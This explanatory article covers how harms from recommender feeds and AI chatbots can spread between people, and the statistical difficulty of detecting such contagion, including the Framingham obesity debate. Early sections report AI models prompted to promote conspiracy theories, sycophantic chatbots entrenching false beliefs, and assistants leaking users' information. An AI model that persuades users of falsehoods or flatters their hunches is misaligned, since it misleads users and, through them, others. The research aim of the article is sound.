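# Identifying whether deployed AI causes harms that spread through social networks

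## What it means for an AI system's harm to spread between people

Recommender systems choose the posts and videos that people see in a social media feed. AI assistants, such as chatbots, answer questions, give advice and draft text. Both affect their users first, but those users post, talk and argue with other people, and people copy one another's habits. A system that changes its users may therefore harm someone who has never used it. The spread from person to person is called contagion, or social influence, and it occurs when one person's state or behaviour causes a change in that of someone connected to them. Epidemiologists face a similar problem in vaccine studies, where a person's risk of infection depends on how many people nearby are vaccinated.

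Suppose a company changes how its algorithm ranks one user's feed, and she starts to see more hostile political posts. She becomes angrier and so do her posts, which her friends read even though the company hasn't changed how it ranks their feeds. Or suppose a man who half believes a conspiracy theory discusses it with a chatbot. He comes away convinced and argues for it to his family, who don't use chatbots.

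Researchers have tested the early links of both chains. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of consenting X users for a week. When the researchers added posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, participants rated their anger 5.13 points higher on a 100-point scale than a control group did. The next link looks weaker. The researchers found no significant change in how often people posted, replied or reposted, and no significant difference in emotions in the post-experiment survey. But a count of posts cannot show whether their tone changed, and the study did not measure participants' friends.

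In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue for it. Standard GPT-4o raised their belief by 11.9 points out of 100. In a later experiment, where participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points. The share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by 8.5 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. Believing something and passing it on are separate steps, so each needs its own test. Willingness to post is also an uncertain guide to what someone will say over dinner, where being wrong may have milder consequences.

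Those models had instructions to mislead, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a chatbot could entrench a false belief without such instructions. A user states a hunch and asks for evidence, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit the hunch instead of a fair sample of the possibilities. Even a perfectly rational user who treats the examples as independent evidence will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Such changes can also last long enough to affect other people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgement after short chatbot discussions persisted for at least two weeks.

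### How an effect gets from a user to someone else

Spread is easiest to observe through content, when a user writes, reposts or forwards something they wouldn't have without the system. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) provides evidence from an intervention that reduced harm. The researchers followed 400 people outside the experiment whose posts participants had often reposted. Participants who received the messages passed on less hate, and this reduced amplification affected people who had never received them. There was little spread to detect between participants, because only 3.39% of the accounts they reposted were in the experiment. Researchers who look for spread only within their own sample can easily miss it.

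Conversation off the platform leaves no such record. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) imagines a teenager who quits social media but whose friends keep showing her posts on their phones. She may also absorb her friends' anxieties when they talk about them together. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people prepared for a discussion by talking to a chatbot, then discussed the same topic with another person by text. Those whose chatbot had always backed their views used more agreeable expressions with the human partner. The sample is small and an arranged text chat differs from family life, but the result shows a chatbot changing how its users treat someone else.

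An assistant may also draft what a user sends to a friend, such as an apology, a piece of advice or a political argument. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants whose operation reaches beyond one user. Of the 123 roles it records, 41 belong to people who communicated with a user through assistant-mediated content or actions. Drafting with an assistant can also change the sender's views. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant became more likely to adopt its stance.

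A fourth way harm can spread is through changes to the network itself. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Users kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm even after it was turned off. Such changes alter who can influence whom from then on. Ties can also weaken. In Felton's example, the teenager who abstains has less company because her friends socialize mostly online, so their habits harm her even though she sees none of their posts.

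Finally, a recommender can carry an effect between strangers. If a ranking rewards popularity, one user's clicks help decide what the next user sees, and a system that retrains on its users' behaviour will learn from behaviour it has already altered. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on this kind of loop, with the result stated in its title. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe a slower version, in which future language models will be trained on data from people whom current models have influenced. They consider the long-run consequences unknown.

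### Harm that is widespread without spreading

A harm can reach millions of people without passing between any of them. If a million users ask the same model for financial advice and it has the same bias each time, they will make similar mistakes even if no two of them ever speak. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this risk behavioural homogenisation. Unlike contagion, it would persist if every tie between users were cut. The two can look the same in real data. For instance, vocabulary associated with language models has turned up in podcasts, but a podcaster may have picked up a word from a chatbot or from another podcaster.

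An AI system can also harm a third party directly. Chen and colleagues found studies in which assistants disclosed more of a user's personal information than the recipient needed, and others in which assistants captured the speech of bystanders. These harms can occur without changing anyone's mood, beliefs or habits. Harm from a cruel AI-written message passes through a person when a user reads the draft, likes it and sends it, but reaches the recipient directly when an agent sends it unprompted.

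The distinction matters because each kind of harm takes different evidence to detect. An ordinary comparison of users with non-users can detect the million separate mistakes, and an inspection of the system's outputs can detect a disclosure. Detecting contagion requires data on who is connected to whom, usually including people who have no account.

### Direct, spillover and global effects

To measure any of this, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians describe this comparison using potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each possible treatment. In the simplest setting, each person has two, such as how angry they would be using a new feed and how angry they would be using the old one. The new feed's effect on that person is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers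 estimate average effects by comparing groups.

When other people's feeds can affect a person's outcome, that person has more than two potential outcomes. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) explain in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* that each person in a population of N then has 2^N potential outcomes, one for each way of assigning the treatment, so each person in a population of four has sixteen.

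In a made-up example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev form a ring in which each person is friends with the two people next to them. Ana and Chloe do not know each other, and neither do Ben and Dev. When all four have the old feed, each scores 20 on an anger scale from 0 to 100. Having the new feed adds 4 points to a person's own score, and each friend who has it adds 2. For simplicity, friends of friends have no influence. There are sixteen ways to assign the two feeds to four people, but only six distinct cases for any one person, because only their own feed and the number of friends with the new feed matter. A rule that groups the arrangements in this way is called an exposure mapping.

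| Who has the new feed | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ana | 24 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Ana and Chloe | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Ana and Ben | 26 | 26 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Everyone | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The **direct effect** is the effect of a person's own exposure to the AI system, with other people's exposure held fixed. Person i's outcome is Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is 1 if that person has the new feed and 0 if not, and z₋ᵢ lists these values for everyone else. The direct effect is Yᵢ(1, z₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, z₋ᵢ). Ana's direct effect when nobody else has the new feed is 24 − 20 = 4.

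The **spillover effect** is the effect on a person of other people's exposure, with the person's own exposure held fixed. Ben keeps the old feed while Ana and Chloe get the new one, and his score rises from 20 to 24, so the spillover effect on him is 4. Someone who never uses the system can still experience a spillover effect. A friend who uses it may pass on the content, for example by showing them an infuriating post, or may become angry and make them angry too. Bhadra and Schweinberger use the word "contagion" only for effects that run through the friend's own outcome, such as the friend's anger in this example.

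The **global treatment effect** is the average outcome if everyone were exposed minus the average outcome if no one were, which here is 28 − 20 = 8. It is the relevant figure for judging what a feed does to a society. It is the sum here of a direct effect of 4 and a spillover effect of 4. Real effects may not simply add, because the direct effect can depend on which feed a person's friends have. For example, someone surrounded by angry friends might react more strongly to an angry feed.

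### How a trial can find no harm where harm exists

Technology companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user independently to the new version or the old one and compares the two groups' averages. Suppose Ana and Chloe are assigned the new feed, and all four people score 24, which is 4 points angrier than they would have been without the new feed. The difference between the groups is zero, so an analyst would conclude that the new feed is harmless, even though a full launch would make all four another 4 points angrier.

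The analyst mistakenly assumed that there was no interference, which is when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Analysts of standard trials make this assumption as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). If it held, Ben would have a single score for the old feed, but in the table he has three (20, 22 and 24), depending on which feed his friends have.

If the draw had given the new feed to Ana and Ben instead, the groups would have averaged 26 and 22, a difference of 4. Over all six ways of choosing two people, the average difference is about 2.7, a third of the global effect. Part of that shortfall arises because the network is so small: once Ana has one of the two places, her friends are less likely to get the other. That part disappears in a large network, but the rest remains. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) shows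 that users in both groups have, on average, the same share of friends with the new version, so friends' influence raises both averages equally and cancels out of the comparison. The difference between the groups is then essentially the direct effect, which is 4 of the 8 points in the example. If the direct effect is zero, the expected difference in a large trial is practically zero too, however much people affect one another. This could happen if a ranking that rewards heated posts upsets readers but doesn't affect the mood of the people who write them.

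This is a practical problem for platforms. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, users with a new version share videos with users who lack it. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that this sharing lowers the estimates from user-level tests.

A trial whose participants don't know each other can still miss harm that spreads between people. Felton imagines a trial that picks one social media user from each of many schools and asks some of them to quit. No participant affects any other, so the no-interference assumption holds within the sample and the comparison is sound. But the trial estimates only the effect of one student quitting while the rest of the school carries on. Felton compares this to one tenant giving up cigarettes in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers, where the second-hand smoke remains. Asking every student in some schools to quit,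 and nobody in the others, would instead estimate the effect of a whole school quitting, which might be much larger.

The argument is a reason to treat small effects in trials of individuals as weak evidence against a large effect on society, but it isn't evidence that the large effect exists. Felton notes that trials of individuals can also overstate the effect on society, because widespread use may push companies to remove harmful content.

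### Without an experiment

Much of the evidence on spread comes from studies without randomization, where friends may resemble each other for reasons other than contagion. One reason is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, which is latent when the data do not record the trait they share. Another is a common cause, an outside event or environment that affects connected people at the same time, such as a layoff at the factory where both work or an AI assistant that both use.

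Researchers can separate these explanations only if the size of the effect is identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions would determine it if observations were unlimited. Often they would not. Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that if researchers see two friends' outcomes at only one moment, and know nothing else, they cannot tell whether the first friend influenced the second, the second influenced the first, or something unobserved affected them both. Surveying more pairs of friends would not solve this problem.

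## The claim that obesity and happiness spread between friends

Researchers have also followed friends for years instead of observing them at a single point in time. *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007), the best-known of these studies, concluded that obesity appears to spread through social ties. A platform's logs also record who is connected to whom and how each user changes, so an auditor could fit the same kind of model to them but would face the same objections.

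### A social network in old paperwork

Researchers on the Framingham Heart Study have examined residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948. In 1971 they enrolled a second cohort of 5,124 people, mostly the original participants' children and the children's spouses, and re-examined them every few years. Staff asked each participant to name relatives and a close friend who would know where to find them, and wrote the answers on tracking sheets.

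Christakis and Fowler typed these sheets into a computer. So many people in the town took part that many of the named friends were also participants, and the study had recorded their weights. The resulting network had 12,067 people, observed at seven examinations between 1971 and 2003. But it contained few friendships. Only 45% of the 5,124 had a friendship with anyone else in the study, and the 3,604 friendships averaged 0.7 per person.

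The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. Let Yₜ be 1 if a person is obese at examination t and 0 if not, let Fₜ be the same for the friend, and let t−1 stand for the previous examination. The model is:

log odds that Yₜ = 1: α + β₁Fₜ + β₂Fₜ₋₁ + β₃Yₜ₋₁ + terms for age, sex, education and examination

The odds are the chance of being obese divided by the chance of not being obese. The β₃ term controls for the person's own earlier weight, and so for much of the influence of their genes and upbringing. The β₂ term, for the friend's earlier obesity, was meant to control for homophily. Christakis and Fowler interpreted β₁ as evidence of contagion because it measures how a person's odds change with the friend's present obesity, with everything else in the model held constant. Both people's present weights come from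 the same round of examinations, so the model does not show who gained weight first.

When a friend named by a participant became obese, the participant's risk of obesity rose by 57%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data if the model is right, was 6% to 123%. The rise was 40% (21% to 60%) when a sibling became obese and 37% (7% to 73%) when a spouse did. Immediate neighbours showed no effect, and friends who lived hundreds of miles away seemed to have as much effect as friends nearby.

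Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*, applied the same kind of model to 4,739 of the participants between 1983 and 2003. They counted as happy anyone who gave the best possible answer to four questions, such as how often they had enjoyed life in the past week. A friend who lived within a mile and became happy raised a person's chance of being happy by 25% (1% to 57%). Friends who lived farther away had no significant effect.

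### Three degrees of influence

Christakis and Fowler also measured how far the resemblance extended. They compared the real network with versions that had the same ties and number of obese people, but with obesity assigned at random. People directly connected to an obese person had about a 45% higher risk of obesity than in the randomised networks. The excess was 20% at two steps and 10% at three, and it disappeared at four. For happiness, the figures at one, two and three steps were 15.3%, 9.8% and 5.6%. Fowler and Christakis conjectured that a "three degrees of influence rule" might hold for many behaviours and emotions.

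This comparison isn't evidence of influence, because shuffling removes every reason for friends to be alike. The real network would show more clustering than the shuffled ones even if friends merely had the same age or income. In *Social Contagion Theory* (2013), a long defence of their work, Christakis and Fowler concede that the evidence behind the rule concerns clustering, and describe the phrase as "evocative, not definitive".

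The resemblance also fades more slowly than simple contagion would predict. Christakis and Fowler give the example of people who each have a 20% chance of influencing a friend, and so should have only a 4% chance (20% of 20%) of influencing that friend's friend. They suggest that some people may be carriers, who become more accepting of weight gain and pass on this attitude without gaining weight themselves. But a trait shared by a whole circle of friends, such as age, could make the resemblance fade slowly without any carriers.

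*The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (Lyons, 2011) adds that the sheets missed many friendships, so two people who look three steps apart may be friends. Christakis and Fowler reply that they also found clustering to three or four degrees in Add Health, a survey of American adolescents who could name up to ten friends and mostly named fewer. This answers the worry about missing friendships, but it doesn't show what causes the clustering.

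### The argument from who named whom

Friends might gain weight together because of a common cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant. Christakis and Fowler tried to rule this out by looking at who had named whom as a friend. A restaurant should affect both friends equally, regardless of who named whom, but influence might mainly affect the person who named the other, because people may imitate only those they consider friends.

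The table shows the estimated rise in a person's chance of becoming obese, or of being happy, when a friend becomes obese or happy. The 2007 paper says only that the association with obesity was not significant when the friend named the person as a friend but the person did not name them back. The 13% for that case and its interval come from Lyons.

| Who named whom | Obesity | Happiness (friends within a mile) |
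|---|---|---|
| Each named the other | 171% (59 to 326) | 63% (12 to 148) |
| Only the person named the friend | 57% (6 to 123) | 25% (1 to 57) |
| Only the friend named the person | 13% (−28 to 68) | 12% (−13 to 47) |

Lyons, a mathematician, objects that these estimates are too imprecise to show a difference. The interval around each estimate (57% and 13%) includes the other. Christakis and Fowler treated an estimate they could not distinguish from zero as if it were zero.

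Two estimates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the gaps between them need to be checked directly. Lyons lists the underlying coefficients with their standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would vary by chance. If the estimates are independent, which is only roughly true, the gap between 57% and 13% is 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gap between 171% and 13% is 2.5 standard errors, which chance is less likely to produce.

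Christakis and Fowler reply that the same ordering appears for many outcomes and in more than one data set, which would be unlikely by chance. This argument has some merit, but the four Framingham studies whose estimates Lyons lists all use the same network. The ordering holds in the studies of obesity, smoking and happiness, but not in the study of loneliness.

Finding the same ordering repeatedly does not answer another of Lyons's objections, which is that homophily would produce it every time. Suppose everyone names the person most like them. If Frank names Linda, she is at least as similar to him as anyone who names him. If Linda names Frank too, the two are likely to be especially similar. Obesity would then correlate most strongly between mutual friends, less strongly between a person and the friends they name, and least between a person and those who name them, even if nobody influenced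 anybody. The same ordering would appear if everyone named whoever lived nearest, but the cause would be shared surroundings.

Homophily explains the result for mutual friends well, but it explains the gap between 57% and 13% less well. If Frank names Linda and she doesn't name him, and both belong to the 1971 cohort, the pair counts towards the 57% when the model predicts his weight and towards the 13% when it predicts hers. Frank is as similar to Linda as she is to him, so homophily could produce a gap only if the people who name friends differed systematically from the people they name. Shalizi and Thomas later showed by simulation that such a difference can be enough. Chance does not readily explain the result for mutual friends, but it could easily explain the gap between 57% and 13%, which would otherwise be the better evidence of influence.

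### What a friend's earlier weight leaves out

The model relied on β₂, the term for the friend's earlier obesity, to deal with homophily. Lyons noticed that β₁ and β₂ came out roughly equal in size and opposite in sign, as though a friend's obesity today raised a person's risk and the same friend's obesity a few years ago lowered it. This is less strange than it looks. Christakis and Fowler say that the model can be read as measuring the effect of a change in the friend's weight, and some algebra shows why:

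β₁Fₜ + β₂Fₜ₋₁ = β₁(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + (β₁ + β₂)Fₜ₋₁

If β₁ + β₂ is close to zero, the last term vanishes and only the change matters.

But friends can also change together for a reason that the records don't contain. Suppose two men become friends at 25 because neither likes exercise. Both are slim at one examination and obese at the next. Their earlier weights don't show their shared dislike of exercise, so the model's estimate of influence includes their joint weight gain. Christakis and Fowler accept that their model assumes no unrecorded similarity of this kind. They think the assumption is reasonable, and cite an analysis by VanderWeele of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the results away. VanderWeele judged the obesity and smoking results reasonably robust, and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. This kind of analysis can't show whether a factor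 that strong exists.

The distance between friends doesn't show whether obesity and happiness are contagious either. Christakis and Fowler are right that a local restaurant is an unlikely explanation if distant friends resemble each other in weight as much as nearby ones do. Lyons concludes from the same finding that homophily is at work, since friends who seldom meet have little chance to influence each other. Christakis and Fowler answer that a norm about acceptable weight may be spreading, which could happen despite infrequent contact, but they did not measure norms. Happiness, by contrast, seemed to spread only over short distances. Contagion through daily contact would produce this pattern, and so would local events that cheer up everyone nearby.

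Lyons's most technical objection is that the model is internally inconsistent. If Frank names Linda but Linda names someone else, Frank's equation contains β₁ times Linda's obesity, while Linda's equation has no term for Frank's. By the rules of probability, if learning that Linda is obese multiplies Frank's odds of obesity by some factor, learning that Frank is obese must multiply Linda's odds by the same factor, with everyone else's weight held fixed. Linda's factor is 1 because her equation has no term for Frank, so Frank's must also be 1. β₁ must then be zero, which is inconsistent with the model's estimate of 57%.

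Christakis and Fowler respond by citing simulations in which Iwashyna and colleagues let people choose friends on the basis of an unrecorded trait. The method usually detected influence when it was present and seldom reported it when it was absent. These results suggest that the method can be useful for detecting influence under some conditions, but they don't show that 57% is the correct size of the effect.

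### Contagious acne, headaches and height

One way to check a method for detecting social contagion is to apply it to traits that should not spread between friends. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, fitted similar models to between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents in Add Health. A friend's acne was associated with 1.62 times the odds of acne (0.91 to 2.89), and a friend's headaches with 1.47 times the odds of headaches (0.93 to 2.33). Height appeared contagious too. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in the teenager's own height (coefficient 0.18, 0.15 to 0.26). All three associations shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for the teenagers' environment.

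An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and the confidence intervals for acne and headaches both include 1. Christakis and Fowler are right that these two results are significant only under a looser threshold than usual. That objection doesn't apply to height, whose interval is far from zero. They argue instead that height might really spread among growing teenagers, who share diets and smoking habits, or that teenagers with tall friends might exaggerate their own height. That may be so, but anyone who accepts that height is contagious loses one of the few outcomes that could have shown the model to be wrong. Christakis and Fowler also note that their models found no spread of health screening or sexual orientation, so the method does not find contagion everywhere.

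The same two critics had already tested the obesity claim in *Is obesity contagious?* (2008). They reproduced the original result in another data set, Add Health, but the estimate fell and was no longer distinguishable from zero once they added standard controls for shared surroundings. Christakis and Fowler respond that friends in Add Health attend the same school, whereas many Framingham friends lived far apart. This is a fair answer to the objection about shared surroundings, but it does not address homophily.

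### When participants are not independent

Christakis and Fowler's method also allowed for repeated measurements of the same person but otherwise treated participants as independent of one another, even though many were relatives, friends or neighbours in the same town. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, show that this can make confidence intervals too narrow and can even make unrelated things appear associated.

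In their simplest example, people stand in a line, and a coin toss decides whether some trait, say income, rises or falls along it. A second toss decides the same for blood pressure. The two traits are unrelated, yet every such line shows a clear correlation, positive half the time and negative otherwise. Weaker correlations of this kind can occur in a network when connected people resemble each other in both traits. In the most extreme of their regression simulations, the estimates varied 2.4 times as much as the standard formula indicated.

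Lee and Ogburn then refitted a version of the obesity model to Framingham siblings, the type of tie with the most data, using outcomes from a single examination. Obesity clustered strongly among siblings. The residuals, the part of each person's outcome that the model did not explain, also clustered, although the model assumes they are independent. The test did not cover friends, and Lee and Ogburn do not claim that the original conclusion is false. Dependence is also compatible with contagion, which would itself make connected people alike. But it undermines the stated precision of the original estimates. The 57% estimate would lose statistical significance if its standard error were only about 15% larger, while the 171% estimate for mutual friends would lose it if its standard error were about 84% larger.

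### The later defence

Christakis returned to the dispute in a comment that the statistician Andrew Gelman republished in *Here’s a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims* (2024). The comment lists studies that reproduced the findings with other data, and a series of experiments. In one, with 24,702 villagers in Honduras, some maternal and child health behaviours spread to at least two degrees of separation. When researchers decide at random who receives a treatment, neither homophily nor a common cause can explain why its effects reach other people. The experiments therefore show that some behaviours spread, but they don't confirm the Framingham estimates, because they concern other behaviours in other places.

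Gelman withdrew his earlier description of the obesity claim as "debunked", but was still convinced that the 2007 paper lacked the evidence for its claims. Christakis maintained that the data did support them, but also wrote that his lab had turned to experiments early on, partly out of frustration with how hard it was to establish causes in this setting.

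## Why similarity between friends does not show influence

The objections to the Framingham studies concern one town and one statistical model, but *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) argues that the problem is more general. If people choose friends partly for a trait that nobody recorded, and that trait also affects the outcome, data on how friends behave cannot show how much they influence one another, however many friends the data cover.

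Shalizi and Thomas start from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Joey jumps and his friend Ian does too, Ian might have been inspired by Joey's example, or the two may have become friends because they both like thrills. Stopping Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only in the first case. An auditor faces the same problem in working out whether protecting one user of an AI system would also protect her friends.

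### An example with no contagion

Suppose that half of a population is lonely, and that loneliness raises the chance of some harm in a given month from 10% to 40%. Nobody influences anybody else, but 80% of friendships are between two lonely people or two people who are not lonely. The researcher can see the friendships and the harm but not who is lonely.

Overall, 25% of people suffer the harm, and 80% of those who do are lonely. If a person's friend has suffered the harm, the person has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of being lonely. Their own risk of the harm is 0.68 × 40% + 0.32 × 10% = 30.4%. The same steps give 23.2% for someone whose friend did not suffer the harm.

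| | Friend suffered the harm | Friend did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the friend is lonely | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the person is lonely | 68% | 44% |
| The person's own risk | 30.4% | 23.2% |

The risk looks 31% higher when a friend has suffered the harm, although the true effect of friends is zero.

If the researcher had paired people at random rather than by friendship, the false effect would not have appeared. A person's risk of harm would have been 25% whether or not the other person in the pair was harmed.

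### The path through an unrecorded trait

Shalizi and Thomas explain this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. Let Y be a person's behaviour, X an unrecorded trait and A the friendship between persons i and j. Contagion would be an arrow running straight from j's earlier behaviour, Yⱼ(t−1), to i's later behaviour, Yᵢ(t). But there is also a roundabout route:

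Yⱼ(t−1) ← Xⱼ → A ← Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t)

Two arrows meet at A because both people's traits affect whether they become friends. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. In the population as a whole, the route is closed at A, since one person's loneliness doesn't predict a stranger's. Restricting the analysis to pairs of friends opens the route. The friend's behaviour is then evidence of the friend's trait, which is evidence of the person's trait, and that trait helps predict the person's later behaviour.

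In a simple linear version of the graph, the false effect is the product of the three links. The same is true in the loneliness example, where loneliness and harm have a correlation of 0.346 and the loneliness of two friends has a correlation of 0.6. This gives 0.346 × 0.6 × 0.346 = 0.072, which is the gap between 30.4% and 23.2%. Many other combinations of links would give the same gap, and so would a true effect of friends with no hidden trait.

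Many studies, including the Framingham ones, control for a person's own past behaviour. This doesn't remove the bias, because the trait, here loneliness, goes on affecting behaviour afterwards. Suppose the harm can recur each month with the same chances, and the researcher looks only at people who didn't suffer it last month. Their risk this month is 27.6% if their friend suffered it last month and 20.3% if not. That is a false effect of 36%, larger than before. Among people who did suffer the harm last month, the false effect is 12%. Averaged over everyone, controlling for last month's harm reduces the gap only from 7.2 to 6.5 percentage points, because whether someone was harmed in a single month is weak evidence of whether they are lonely.

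A record covering many months would be a better guide if loneliness stayed constant and kept causing the same harm. But some traits matter only when something new happens, so past records contain little trace of them. Shalizi and Thomas add that the route stays open even if researchers include a third person, allow friendships to change over time, or assume that every relationship between variables is linear.

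### Asymmetry without influence

Shalizi and Thomas also tested Christakis and Fowler's argument based on who named whom as a friend, by simulating networks of 400 people who never affect one another. Each person has a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and people with similar values are more likely to be acquainted. Each person names one acquaintance as a friend, favoring those with values near the middle of the range. An outcome then grows over two periods, faster in people with higher values of the trait.

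The researchers predicted each person's final outcome from the earlier outcomes of that person, the friend they had named, and anyone who had named them. Over 5,000 simulated networks, the average coefficient was 0.026 for the named friend and 0.002 for those who had named the person. The difference had the sign expected from influence in about 77% of the runs, whereas an unbiased method would give that sign about half the time. Friends who named each other showed the largest apparent effect, as they had in Framingham.

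The asymmetry arises for two reasons. People named as friends are closer to the middle of the trait's range than the people who name them. The relationship between the trait and the outcome is also not linear, so the regression fits differently in different parts of that range. Subtracting each person's starting value would not remove the asymmetry, because the trait also determines how fast the outcome grows.

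The simulation shows that the pattern can arise without influence. It does not show that this happened in Framingham, and 77% is not the share of runs with a statistically significant difference. Shalizi and Thomas leave open the possibility that a very large asymmetry would still be good evidence of influence, if someone could work out how large an asymmetry homophily alone can produce.

### The reflection problem

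The economist Charles Manski described a different obstacle in 1993. It arises when researchers study the influence of a group's average, for example the average anxiety in a school class. In the standard linear-in-means model, a student's outcome yᵢ depends on their own characteristic xᵢ, the class average of that characteristic x̄, and the class average of the outcome ȳ:

yᵢ = α + δxᵢ + γx̄ + βȳ + noise

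Let x be the hours a student spends with an AI assistant and y the student's anxiety. Then δ is the effect of the student's own use, and γ is the effect of classmates' use with their anxiety held fixed, perhaps because they have less time for company. β is the contagion of anxiety itself. The trouble is that the class's average anxiety comes out of the same equation. Averaging over a large class and solving for ȳ, with β below 1, gives:

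ȳ = [α + (δ + γ)x̄] / (1 − β)

Average anxiety therefore changes in fixed proportion to average use, so a regression cannot separate their effects. Putting this expression back into the first equation leaves only two slopes that can be estimated from the data, δ and the slope on x̄, which is (γ + βδ)/(1 − β). If both slopes are 1, the data fit two different explanations equally well. Anxiety might not be contagious, with classmates' use affecting it directly (β = 0, γ = 1), or it might be strongly contagious, with classmates' use having no direct effect (β = 0.5, γ = 0).

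This problem would remain even if a school assigned students to classes at random and recorded every relevant trait. Latent homophily, by contrast, comes from how people end up together, and it persists even when the researcher knows who acted first and can trace each friendship separately.

If both slopes equal 1, an extra hour of use by everyone raises anxiety by 2 points under either explanation. An auditor therefore doesn't need β to estimate the global treatment effect, but does need it to predict whether treating one student's anxiety would calm the others. Latent homophily also biases the estimate of the global effect, because lonely students may cluster in the same classes and also use the assistant more.

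Data on individual friendships can sometimes overcome the reflection problem. If Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Chloe, but Ana has never met Chloe, then Chloe's characteristics might serve as an instrument, a source of variation that changes Ben's behaviour and affects Ana only through Ben. This fails under latent homophily, because Chloe probably resembles Ana in ways the data don't record. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, reject instruments associated with a person's place in the network for this reason. Influence is even harder to show when the data record everybody's outcome at the same moment. Thomas (2012), in *The Social Contagion Hypothesis*, tried various alternatives to the Framingham model and remained pessimistic about showing contagion of health outcomes or product adoption from such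 data.

### Recording the trait, or inferring it

According to Shalizi and Thomas, a researcher can avoid mistaking similarity for influence by recording either all the traits that affect the outcome or all the traits that affect who becomes friends with whom. In the loneliness example, a researcher who knew who was lonely would find that lonely people have a 40% risk whatever happens to their friends, and the false effect would disappear.

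It is hard to know whether a study has accounted for every relevant similarity between friends. Aral and colleagues studied how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger, and matched people on 46 characteristics before comparing those with and without friends who had adopted it. Shalizi and Thomas consider this a high-quality study, but point out that matching accounts only for recorded characteristics. The effects of any remaining similarity are counted as contagion.

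Shalizi and McFowland propose inferring the missing trait from the network. If lonely people mostly befriend lonely people, the network will tend to split into two clusters, and a person's cluster will show whether they are lonely. The two researchers prove that, in suitable networks, controlling for these inferred clusters gives the right answer as the network grows, with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of people. A similar result holds when the trait varies continuously.

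The proof, however, requires that the network formed exactly according to one of two standard models, and that the researcher knows which. It also requires that every lasting trait that affects the behaviour is either fully reflected in a person's position in the network or unrelated to it. I don't expect a real friendship network to meet these conditions, and Shalizi and McFowland say that many natural networks fall outside their results. Inferred clusters may still reduce the bias, but without an experiment for comparison, a researcher cannot tell by how much.

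### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the data cannot determine the size of an effect, they may still limit it to a range, but these bounds also depend on assumptions. Shalizi and McFowland note that VanderWeele's bounds require the hidden trait to have only two values and not to interact with anything else. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's bounds require the behaviour to follow the same rules at every age.

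VanderWeele's test of the Framingham results, which asked how strong a hidden trait would have to be, was a sensitivity analysis. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, gives a formula for such an analysis, which needs two kinds of number. R_Y is the risk of the most susceptible type divided by the risk of the least susceptible. R_U measures how much the mix of types differs between two groups, as the largest ratio between a type's shares in them. The hidden trait can then inflate a comparison by at most:

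B = (R_Y × R_U) / (R_Y + R_U − 1)

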